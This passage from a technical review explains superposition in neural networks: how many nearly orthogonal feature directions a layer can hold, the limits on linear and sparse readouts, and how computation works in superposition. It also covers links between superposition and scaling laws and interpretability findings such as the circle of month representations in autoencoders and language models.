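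With μ = 0.2, that allows more than 10¹⁷ directions in 4,096 dimensions, and doubling the width squares the number. The result is sensitive to the tolerance, and with μ = 0.1 the same argument guarantees only about 28,000. For a million random directions, the largest of the 500 billion pairwise overlaps would be around 0.11, which is seven times the Welch bound but still corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees.

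Any two of these directions are easy to tell apart, but a layer's activations are a sum of many directions, and small overlaps can add up. If the directions are arranged randomly, a typical feature that is absent will still get a reading of about 0.7 when the ten features with directions closest to its own are active together. The hundred closest produce a reading of 6.2. Ten features picked at random would typically produce a reading of 0.05, and a hundred would produce 0.16.

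Two different sums of directions can also be equal, even when the directions are as far apart as possible, as they are in the triangle. Sparsity rules out most of the sums that could be confused with each other.

Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, which 4,096 numbers could hold at less than one bit each. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to read those features out.

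### What each readout can recover

The simplest readout takes the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction and counts the feature as present if the result is above 1/2. With random directions and ten active features, the interference has a typical size of 0.05. An error would require interference ten times that size, which practically never happens. With 100 active features, the threshold is only 3.2 times the typical interference. The readout for any one feature is still right on 99.93% of inputs, but with a million features, about 690 absent features are counted as present on a typical input. If all features are equally common, a feature counted as present is actually present only about one time in eight.

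A threshold of 0.75 works better, with about one absent feature read as present and about five of the hundred active features missed. But it works only because every active feature in the example has a strength of exactly 1. It would miss most features that are active at half strength.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this kind of estimate into a guarantee. For random directions and a fixed set of k active features, with no other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

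m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2d/δ)

For an error of at most 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, ten active features need about 1,530 dimensions and 100 need about 15,300. By this formula, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

Garg and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that one fixed linear map work for every possible combination of k active features. They proved that a width proportional to k²·log d is enough, and that no linear map works with a width much below (k²/log k)·log(d/k). The k² arises because keeping the total error below ε allows each of the k active features to contribute only ε/k, and the width needed to keep all overlaps below a given level grows as one over that level squared.

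Sparse optimisation needs much less width. Its best-known form, basis pursuit, finds the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, including most random ones, this recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width proportional to k·log(d/k). *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result to propose sparse coding as the way to extract interpretable features from a network's activations.

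The table evaluates these expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constants in front.

| Readout and guarantee | Growth of the width | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, every input: enough | k²·ln d | 1,382 | 138,155 |
| One linear map, every input: needed | (k²/ln k)·ln(d/k) | 500 | 20,000, outside the proof's range |
| Linear readout, a typical input: enough | k·ln d | 138 | 1,382 |
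| Sparse optimisation, every input: enough | k·ln(d/k) | 115 | 921 |

These numbers leave out constant factors, so they aren't widths and can't be compared directly with 4,096. The constants can be large. For the first row, the proof by Garg and colleagues gives about 22,000 dimensions with ten active features and an error of 0.5. With 100 active features it gives 2.2 million, more than it would take to give every feature its own dimension. The table does show that going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies the first row by 100 and the last by 8.

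The lower bound in the second row is also limited, because Garg and colleagues prove it only when k grows no faster than log d, which is about 14 here. More exactly, the proof needs the permitted error to exceed √5·k^1.5/√d. That threshold is 0.07 for k = 10, so the bound applies to any useful accuracy. For k = 100 it is 2.2, more than twice the full strength of a feature, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

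Adding a ReLU after the linear map doesn't remove this limit. In the small autoencoder, the ReLU improved the estimate of each feature's strength by setting negative readings to zero. But a ReLU never puts a lower reading above a higher one, so if its output is positive exactly when a feature is present, a threshold on the linear reading would already have separated the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound has the same form for readouts with a bias and any function with this property. This fits the results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who show that the ReLU readout finds the right set of active features for nearly all random inputs when k is up to the order of m/log d. If it has to work for every input, k can only be up to the order of √m, even with the best-spread directions.

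Real inputs probably lie between the typical and the worst case. The typical case assumes that features with overlapping directions are no more or less likely than other features to occur together. Related features tend to occur together and may also have overlapping directions, which would break this assumption.

### Computing with features takes more width than storing them

Besides returning the features it received, a layer may have to compute the logical AND of two of them, such as "in French and about a dog". Li and colleagues calculated how wide the stored vector must be for one threshold unit per pair to read the AND of every pair. A million features make about 500 billion pairs. With random directions, their formulas give between 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions for ten active features and between 21,000 and 29,000 for a hundred, depending on how the threshold is set and how strictly errors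 are counted. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of very many features, but a width of 4,096 looks sufficient for ten active features.

But this takes 500 billion units. Adler and Shavit studied the more realistic case in which the outputs also have to share neurons. Their networks compute the ANDs of d′ pairs of input features, and the weights determine which pairs. The number of neurons these networks need grows at least as fast as √(d′·log d′). Storing d′ features, with a fixed number active, takes a width that grows only as log d′. Ignoring constants, these formulas give about 4,500 neurons for computing a million features and 20 for storing them.

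The limit comes from a counting argument. A million ANDs can be put in a million factorial orders, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. The weights must hold all of that information. A square matrix for a layer with 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights, so at a few bits per weight it can hold that much, but not many times more. In general, a layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound keeps this form even if the network makes errors on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half.

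Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with about √d′·log d′ neurons. In the main case, each AND gets its own random set of neurons. The network first recovers the input features approximately, then adds both inputs of the AND to each neuron in its set and subtracts 1. After a ReLU, those neurons are at 1 if both inputs are present and at 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, so some neurons also respond to other pairs, but averaging over a set and applying a threshold removes these errors. The construction is exact when at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features requires about k·2^k·log d times as many neurons. The factor k·2^k is about 10,000 for ten active features and about 10^32 for a hundred, which makes the construction impractical.

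The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and a network built for one particular list may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues use this to explain an apparent conflict with a construction by Hänni and colleagues. That construction computes the ANDs of all pairs, and its width grows only about as √d when the inputs are themselves in superposition. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. When each input has its own coordinate, the width grows even more slowly, as the eighth power of log d. But for a million features that power is about 25 billion, so the slow growth is little help.

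### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide a small example of training finding such weights. Its 50-neuron network was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and it did better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

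Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and passed them straight to the output alongside the neurons' contribution. Each output picked up a little of every other input, and correcting this leak became part of the neurons' task. When the researchers removed the leak, the network did no better than the network that ignores half its inputs. A network trained with the leak also lost its advantage when they removed the leak and continued training. Weights built only from the leak reproduced the pattern of losses but not the full performance, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

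Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then kept the leak out and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, but as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power, so ignoring a function is penalized much more heavily.

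The resulting network gives each feature a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To test this description, the researchers placed the activation values produced by one feature on another feature's neurons. For every pair with codes of equal length, the strongest output was the second feature. They also replaced the weights with a version that had the same codes but only three adjustable numbers. This raised the loss by 13%, while a network that ignores half the functions has 28 times the loss. The outputs were consistently too small, which limits how much each feature leaks into the others.

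This is fairly strong evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and also evidence that the choice of loss can decide whether it does. Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence in 400 networks. Training on the fourth power of the error gave interference within 0.02% of the minimum, while training on squared error gave 19 to 32 times the minimum. All of these networks are small and their tasks are artificial. Language models are trained with yet another loss, and it isn't clear which of the two results is the better guide to them.

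### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to predict a feature. The million-feature layer shows why a network can represent a feature even when the best linear probe predicts it badly.

With ten active features, a threshold on a feature's own direction almost never makes a mistake. But if all features are independent and equally common, the best linear prediction of a feature's value explains only m/d, or 0.4%, of its variance. The feature is present on one input in 100,000, so nearly all the variation in the reading is interference, even though each bit of interference is tiny. If half the inputs in the test set contained the feature, the same reading would explain 99% of the variance. All three results describe the same representation and differ only in the test data and the choice of score.

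With more active features, a linear probe can also fail under any score. Features may then be too crowded for weighted sums to read but still recoverable by sparse optimisation. Vompa looked for signs of this in real models by comparing ordinary sparse autoencoders, which read all features in one step, with versions that refine their estimate repeatedly. For an image model, refinement raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. For the language model Qwen3-4B, both kinds explained 99.9%, but replacing the real activations with one refined version's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions less than half as much as using the ordinary autoencoder's. Refinement therefore recovers something that the one-step readout misses, but this does not establish that the missing part consists of crowded features.

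A failed probe is better evidence about what the next layer can use. Each neuron in that layer starts from a weighted sum, as the probe does, so none of them can use a feature in a single step if no weighted sum picks it out. Later layers may still be able to use the feature, because a transformer with enough layers can carry out a form of sparse recovery.

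## Overlap between word directions as language models grow wider

Anyone with a language model's weights can compute every overlap between the directions in its output layer, without estimating those directions first. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 tokens. The output layer has one vector for each token, and the inner product of that vector with the final activations is the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

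In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used these vectors to test an explanation of neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. They proposed that wider models predict better because their feature directions overlap less.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues adapted the small autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, making all features equally important but letting some be active more often than others. In the main case, the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates activity in fewer features.

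The researchers controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Under strong decay, rare features lose their directions, because representing them reduces the loss too little to offset the shrinkage. They also reversed the decay, so that it pushed each feature's vector towards length one and even rare features kept a direction. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

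In the weak regime, the network represents roughly the m most common features with little overlap and drops the rest. The loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. If α is above 1 and there are very many features, the total frequency of the dropped features falls as m^(−(α−1)), so the loss follows a power law only because the feature frequencies do. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by about 13%.

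In the strong regime, the network represents nearly all features and their directions overlap. The loss then fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the width, for many frequency distributions, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. Steep distributions are an exception. Shi and colleagues note that the exponent for these approaches 2(α − 1), which is above 1 when α is above 1.5. The same exponent would result if the network stored about the m² most common features well and lost the others.

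### From overlap to loss

When features far outnumber the m dimensions, evenly spread directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, close to the minimum that the Welch bound implies. But the ReLU and the bias remove most of the resulting interference, so showing that the loss also falls as 1/m requires a further argument.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derived the loss for equally common features. The interference in any one readout again has a variance proportional to k/m. Keeping the readouts of the many inactive features at zero takes a negative bias of about √(2·ln(d/k)) times the typical interference. As in the pentagon, the bias also lowers the readouts of active features, and longer directions correct this only on average, so strong features read slightly too high and weak ones too low. Summed over all features, the squared error is approximately

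loss ≈ 2σ²·(k²/m)·ln(d/k)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength. The typical interference shrinks as 1/√m, so the bias can shrink at the same rate, and the squared error falls as 1/m. Most of this error is the cost of suppressing interference, and only a little comes from interference that gets past the ReLU. If every active feature had the same strength, σ² would be zero and this term would disappear.

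Language models are trained on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the token that comes next. Small random errors in the scores raise the average cross-entropy by about half their variance, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If overlap causes score errors with a variance proportional to 1/m, the extra loss should also fall as 1/m.

### Measurements on four model families

Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The token vectors did not split into a represented group and a group with lengths near zero, so by this measure the models were in the strong regime. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width.

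In the Pythia family, the width grows from 512 to 5,120 while the vocabulary stays at about 50,000 tokens, so the number of tokens per dimension falls from 98 to 10. The typical overlap between random directions would fall from 0.044 to 0.014 over the same range.

The researchers then fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to m^(−a), and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. The published scaling law for Chinchilla, a set of language models from DeepMind, implies an exponent of about 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, though 0.91 is about two error bars below it.

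The comparison with the weak regime is more informative. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1. If a model with 50,000 tokens represented only the m most common, increasing m from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions would lower the total frequency of the dropped tokens from 34% to 22%. That is an exponent of about 0.3 over this range, far below 0.91. If tokens are the relevant features, the strong regime fits much better.

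The overlaps themselves are weaker evidence, since random directions would show the same 1/m scaling. Overlap in an output layer can even change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's vector changes the overlaps, but it shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The output vectors are also the directions along which the model reads a prediction, and earlier layers may write that prediction along different directions.

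### Whether overlap causes the loss

Shi and colleagues object that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer in which each token is a feature, but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The many layers before the output have their own features, and an error in any of these layers can affect the prediction. Different mechanisms can also produce the same exponent. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss.

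Depth is one alternative explanation, because wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two effects with the formula

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that scaling cannot remove. They chose the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients and L₀, so a good fit shows that a 1/m term is compatible with the losses, but not that 1 is the best exponent.

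For Pythia, they fitted the width and depth terms and L₀ to only six models, and they acknowledge that the evidence for these terms is less conclusive than for training time. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range of shapes, and the formula fits them well. The effects of width and depth cannot be separated in a third family, Farseer, because its width and depth grow in exact proportion, which makes 1/m and 1/ℓ proportional to each other.

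Even if the formula is right, width accounts for only part of the benefit of scale. When a fixed computing budget is divided optimally, the formula's training, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Overlap would then explain a third of the loss that further scaling could remove.

Superposition also does not seem to explain how loss falls with training time. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a training exponent near 1 in a toy model with superposition, whereas Liu and Gore found about 1/3 in language models and attribute it to the softmax. The more common view is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, as they do in the weak regime. Liu and Gore suggest that the data may set the exponent early in training and the softmax may set it later.

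*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) examines the whole network instead of one layer. At a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must have fewer layers, so the paper compares 152 trained combinations of width and depth across twelve parameter budgets. It measures "gradient superposition", which is high when the model responds strongly to small changes in its input and those responses share directions. Between 10 million and 50 million parameters, both this measure and the loss were low in a region of model shapes. This supports a link between loss and a kind of overlap, but the evidence is correlational, and the overlap is between the network's responses rather than between feature directions.

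Independent support for the 1/m account is still limited. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote the original paper and three of the four follow-ups described here, all except the study of model shapes.

### When a wider layer becomes more crowded

If the set of features is fixed, as it is for a vocabulary, a wider layer is less crowded and its directions are better separated. This may not be true if the number of represented features also changes.

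Guo and colleagues studied autoencoders with 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 were active on each input. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped others, even though all were equally common and equally important. As the width increased, the number of represented features at first grew faster than the number of dimensions, so the layer became more crowded until nearly all the features had directions, and then less crowded.

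Up to a constant factor, the critical width at which this happens is k·ln(d/k), or about 265 for these networks. It exists because dropping a feature adds an error that does not depend on width, while representing it adds interference that shrinks as the layer widens. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and falls slowly with width. The 1/m law holds only well above the critical width.

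If features differ in frequency, the rarest get directions last and the critical width is higher. But the total loss is lower, because training gives common features a larger share of the space and they receive less interference.

For the layer with a million features and 100 active at once, k·ln(d/k) is 921, so 4,096 dimensions would probably be enough to represent every feature. With about 550 active features, the expression reaches 4,096 and the network might start to drop some features. Guo and colleagues cite some evidence of such a threshold in language models from Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width that grows in the same way as k·ln(d/k), the loss levelled off at a floor that Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features.

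Above the critical width, the loss formula gives the effect of using extra width to store more features. The last column of the table lists the squared error per active feature, as a percentage of the error from dropping that feature. The values are for feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in the experiments.

| Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Features per dimension | Typical overlap | Error compared with dropping the feature |
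|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 million | 100 | 244 | 0.016 | 11.2% |
| 8,192 | 1 million | 100 | 122 | 0.011 | 5.6% |
| 8,192 | 2 million | 100 | 244 | 0.011 | 6.0% |
| 8,192 | 2 million | 200 | 244 | 0.011 | 11.2% |

Doubling a layer's width halves the error if the features stay the same. Most of that gain remains if the number of stored features also doubles, even though the layer then has as many features per dimension as before. But if twice as many features are also active at once, the gain disappears, even though each pair of directions still overlaps less than in the narrower layer.

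The output layer corresponds to the second row, because its vocabulary stays fixed as the model widens. The inner layers of a wider model could correspond to any of the last three rows. Measuring the overlap between directions cannot show which, because the overlap is the same in all three.

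## The months of the year in a text autoencoder

In most of the small networks described so far, the features were independent, and overlap between two of them added error that the network kept low. Words in real text are correlated, so a passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on words from Wikipedia and found that overlap between related words can improve the reconstruction.

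### Ten thousand words as features

The Bag-of-Words Superposition setup uses text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that record which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The training set has about 1.6 million samples and the validation set has 180,000.

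The network is the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with d = 10,000 and a width m that varies between experiments. A version without the ReLU serves as a comparison. Feature i is now a simple fact about a passage, such as that the word "December" appears in it, and its direction is again a column of W. The features are known, unlike those of a language model, and their co-occurrence patterns come from real text, which the earlier toy models did not use.

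### How interference can support the signal

As before, the readout of word i is a signal plus interference from the other words:

f′_i = ReLU( |w_i|²·f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i )

With independent features, the interference says nothing about f_i. With related features it can be good evidence for f_i.

Suppose two words always appear together, and the network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. Each word's overlap with itself and with the other is then 0.5. When both are present, each word's readout is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, where half is signal from the word itself and half is interference from the other. The network stores only the sum of the two words, but this is enough to recover both because they always appear together. McGrath found the same arrangement for two independent features, where storing only the sum loses information.

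Real words sometimes appear apart. When only one of the two is present, both readouts are 0.5, instead of 1 for the present word and 0 for the absent one. Raising the weights to 0.87 and adding a bias of −0.5 keeps both readouts at 1 when the words appear together and lowers them to 0.25 when one appears alone. This halves the error for the absent word but increases it for the present word.

The months show the same effect with more features. Suppose their presence, relative to each month's average, follows a smooth wave around the year. A passage centred on December has a lot of December, a little less November and January, and less June than usual. This variation fits in a plane. The best linear network gives the months twelve directions in that plane, 30 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1/6. In the December passage, the word "December" contributes only a sixth of its own readout,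 while November and January together contribute a quarter. June contributes another sixth because its overlap with December is negative and its value is below average, which makes their product positive.

In general, the best autoencoder without a ReLU projects the data onto its m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If all the variation fits in m dimensions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference in feature i is exactly (1 − |w_i|²)·f_i, the part of f_i missing from the signal. The variation in text only approximately fits in m dimensions, and the remainder leaves an error. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of this error, as it does for independent features.

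Prieto and colleagues also compared the two solutions by the size of their weights. The solution that filters out interference needs a direction of length about one for each word it represents, so its squared weights add up to about d for d words. In the shared solution, WᵀW is a projection with m eigenvalues equal to one, so the squared weights add up to m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the shared solution if the text is regular enough for 200 components to reconstruct it well.

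### Circles, opposite pairs and clusters

To see when each solution arises, Prieto and colleagues first used only twelve artificial features with a yearly pattern. They picked a random point on a circle for each sample and made features near that point likely to be active. The autoencoder without a ReLU always learned the projection onto the main components. The one with a ReLU did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions, so its twelve directions reflected the circle in the data. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs, and pairing features from opposite sides of the circle causes little error because they seldom occur together. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and no longer overlapped with the others.

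The data had the same yearly pattern throughout, so the angles between directions depend on the number of dimensions available as well as on how the features are related. A pair of directions with an overlap near −1 in an eight-dimensional network may be at right angles in a twelve-dimensional one.

The researchers looked for clusters among the Wikipedia words using UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping neighbours together where possible. At a width of 200, words clustered by meaning, for example into verbs, names and sports, and the science words had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At a width of 800 the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. Clusters also appeared with two other methods of drawing the points, so they are probably not an artefact of UMAP. Language models are usually trained with weight decay,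 which may help explain the clusters that researchers have found in dictionaries of their features.

Clusters also appeared among words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained. A word's direction can therefore lie in the right topic cluster even when the network barely stores whether the word is present. Judging the network by these clusters would overestimate how much it stores about individual words.

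In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they usually occur. Principal component analysis of the data's month columns, without a network, gave the same circle. As the network's width grew, the months moved towards right angles to one another earlier than the Roman numerals did, because months are more common in the text and so gain more from separate directions.

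The researchers found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words seen so far, which is also a reconstruction task. Longer passages contain more words but vary along fewer main components, so a linear readout can reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. The choice of 20 lines or paragraphs per sample therefore affects how much interference helps.

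### Words read from their context

The clearest evidence that interference helps is that the readout for "Christmas" is usually more accurate in a real passage than when the word appears alone. Alone, the word gives a readout of only 0.2, when the correct value is 1. In 81% of the validation passages that contain it, interference from other words brings the readout closer to 1, and "December" and "day" are among the words that contribute. When all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months does not produce a false "Christmas".

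"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network hardly reconstructs the word when it appears alone, but explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames in real passages. When the usual context appears without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress most of the false output for it.

The name "the word 'Beatles' appears" is therefore only partly right for this direction. The readout could be near zero for a passage that mentions the Beatles once in an article on another subject. "This passage is about the Beatles" describes the response better. The two descriptions usually agree in Wikipedia, so the network can save weights by treating them as the same.

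Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if its direction overlaps with others and a linear readout can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. It is nonlinearly superposed if only a nonlinear readout can. A linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the months, none of which were at right angles to each other, so they count as linearly superposed. In a network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 50%, the 522 most frequent words were also linearly superposed, and another 4,073 were nonlinearly superposed. The network did not recover the remaining words, about 5,400, to this standard.

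These counts are weaker evidence for helpful interference than the comparison with single words. The 522 words are fewer than the 800 dimensions, so the network could have given each word its own dimension. A small remaining overlap would still put them in the linear class. A linear readout can also succeed by cancelling the overlap rather than using it, as in the first section's example of two directions at 60 degrees. The definition depends only on which kind of readout works, so finding out whether the overlap helps requires testing a word with and without its context.

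### Two sets of features that never meet

Features that exclude each other produce a different pattern. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a similar autoencoder on two sets of 100 features. Each input used only one set, with two random features from it active at strengths between 0 and 1. The researchers then examined the virtual weights, the effective connections between features. In this kind of autoencoder, these are the entries of WᵀW, so the connection between two features is their overlap.

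Connections between the sets varied more than connections within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because, with a ReLU, a negative overlap causes errors only when both features are active, and features from different sets are never active together.

The features in each set are very nearly independent, although Olah and colleagues describe them as correlated. Any two from the same set occur together in one in 9,900 inputs, compared with one in 10,000 for independent features of the same frequency. There is therefore almost no positive correlation to make interference constructive, and the experiment isolates the effect of exclusion. The experiment appears only in an appendix to an informal note, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in all of the note's results.

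Together with the Wikipedia words, this example suggests that a direction can have large overlaps for two opposite reasons. "December" overlaps positively with "Christmas" because they occur together, while a feature from one set overlaps negatively with a feature from the other because the two never occur together. The ReLU readout shows only the positive overlaps, so someone who checks which inputs activate a direction will miss the features that overlap negatively with it. Subtracting that direction from the activations would still raise those features' readouts.

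### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the circle follows from a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these rates, each month's row is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are always waves around the year. One cosine and sine pair completes one cycle, another completes two, and so on, up to a wave that alternates from month to month.

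The one-cycle pair is the strongest, and plotting the months along it gives a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions, and Prieto and colleagues saw one of these ripples in their network. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes for simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. They found that the predictions also matched the internal activations of large language models.

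They then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. They also left out "May" because it has another meaning. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The order survives because other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The family of "December" is therefore much larger than the twelve months, and a method that separates the months from each other would leave most of the seasonal signal in place.

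On this account, a network that compresses text will produce a circle because the text has this pattern, even if no later step uses the circle to work with dates.

### Presence and value

Some circles do have a use. Small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often in their training data. Prieto and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as the presence of the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Plotting inputs by two value-coding features can produce a circle or a map without superposition.

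The researchers demonstrated this with a network trained to predict in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. A linear readout fitted to some of the 1,000 cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions in the city vectors and replaced everything else with its average, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinate directions, it fell to 22%. For addition modulo 113, accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine directions and 3% without them.

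Scaling also affects the two kinds of feature differently. Doubling the amount of a presence-coding direction makes the feature stronger, whereas doubling the amount of a cosine direction changes the value to a different one, possibly above 1, which no angle's cosine can be. A label such as "more December" therefore makes sense only for presence-coding directions.

A language model could represent a month such as December as a word that is present or absent, as a position in the year, or as both.

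### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, are an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both active.

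Real activations meet these conditions only to varying degrees, so Engels and colleagues scored them. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, an older language model, and ranked 1,000 of the groups by how hard they were to reduce. The groups for days, months and years of the 20th century all ranked in the top 28. Few of the other groups had a clear interpretation, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

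This test examines how the activations are distributed, which also depends on how the network arranged the features. Twelve separate month features would count as reducible if they were at right angles, but as irreducible if compression had pushed them into a circle. Prieto and colleagues therefore argue that a circle of months is compatible with twelve one-dimensional features. Showing that the circle is the real unit requires evidence that the network uses it.

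Engels and colleagues looked for such evidence in questions like "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly, Mistral 7B answered 125, and GPT-2 answered only 10, although it also has the circle. In Llama and Mistral, they moved the activation to another month's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on" also shifted a weekday's position towards the day before, so positions between two days seem to have meaning too.

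*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of these models, adds months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by rotating the circle. For "six months after August", it first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Moving the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem made the model output 14. The same procedure often produced the correct sum, 30, for "twenty months after October", even though the model gets that question wrong. The addition uses 28 neurons in layer 18, and at the position where it takes place, no circle of months is reliably detectable until layers 22 to 25.

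The two results are compatible. The model can get the month in the question from the circle, even if it uses another code for the calculation that follows. But an edit that changes the answer shows only that the circle carries the month into the calculation, and gives little evidence about whether the model uses the circular shape.

A different task provides stronger evidence that a model uses a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

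One dimension would be too few, because 150 points on a line would either be too close together to tell apart or need an enormous range of activation strengths. Giving each count its own dimension would be wasteful, and noise in the estimate would make it fragile. On the curve, neighbouring counts overlap positively, counts further apart overlap negatively, and counts further apart still overlap positively again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern arises whenever many such points are placed in a few dimensions. In superposition terms, this overlap is interference, though here most of it is between similar counts.

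The model uses the shape of this curve. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width. The two curves align when the line is nearly full. A single linear readout also explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so someone who saw only that result could wrongly conclude that the model stores the count along one direction.

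### Whether "December" has a meaning apart from its family

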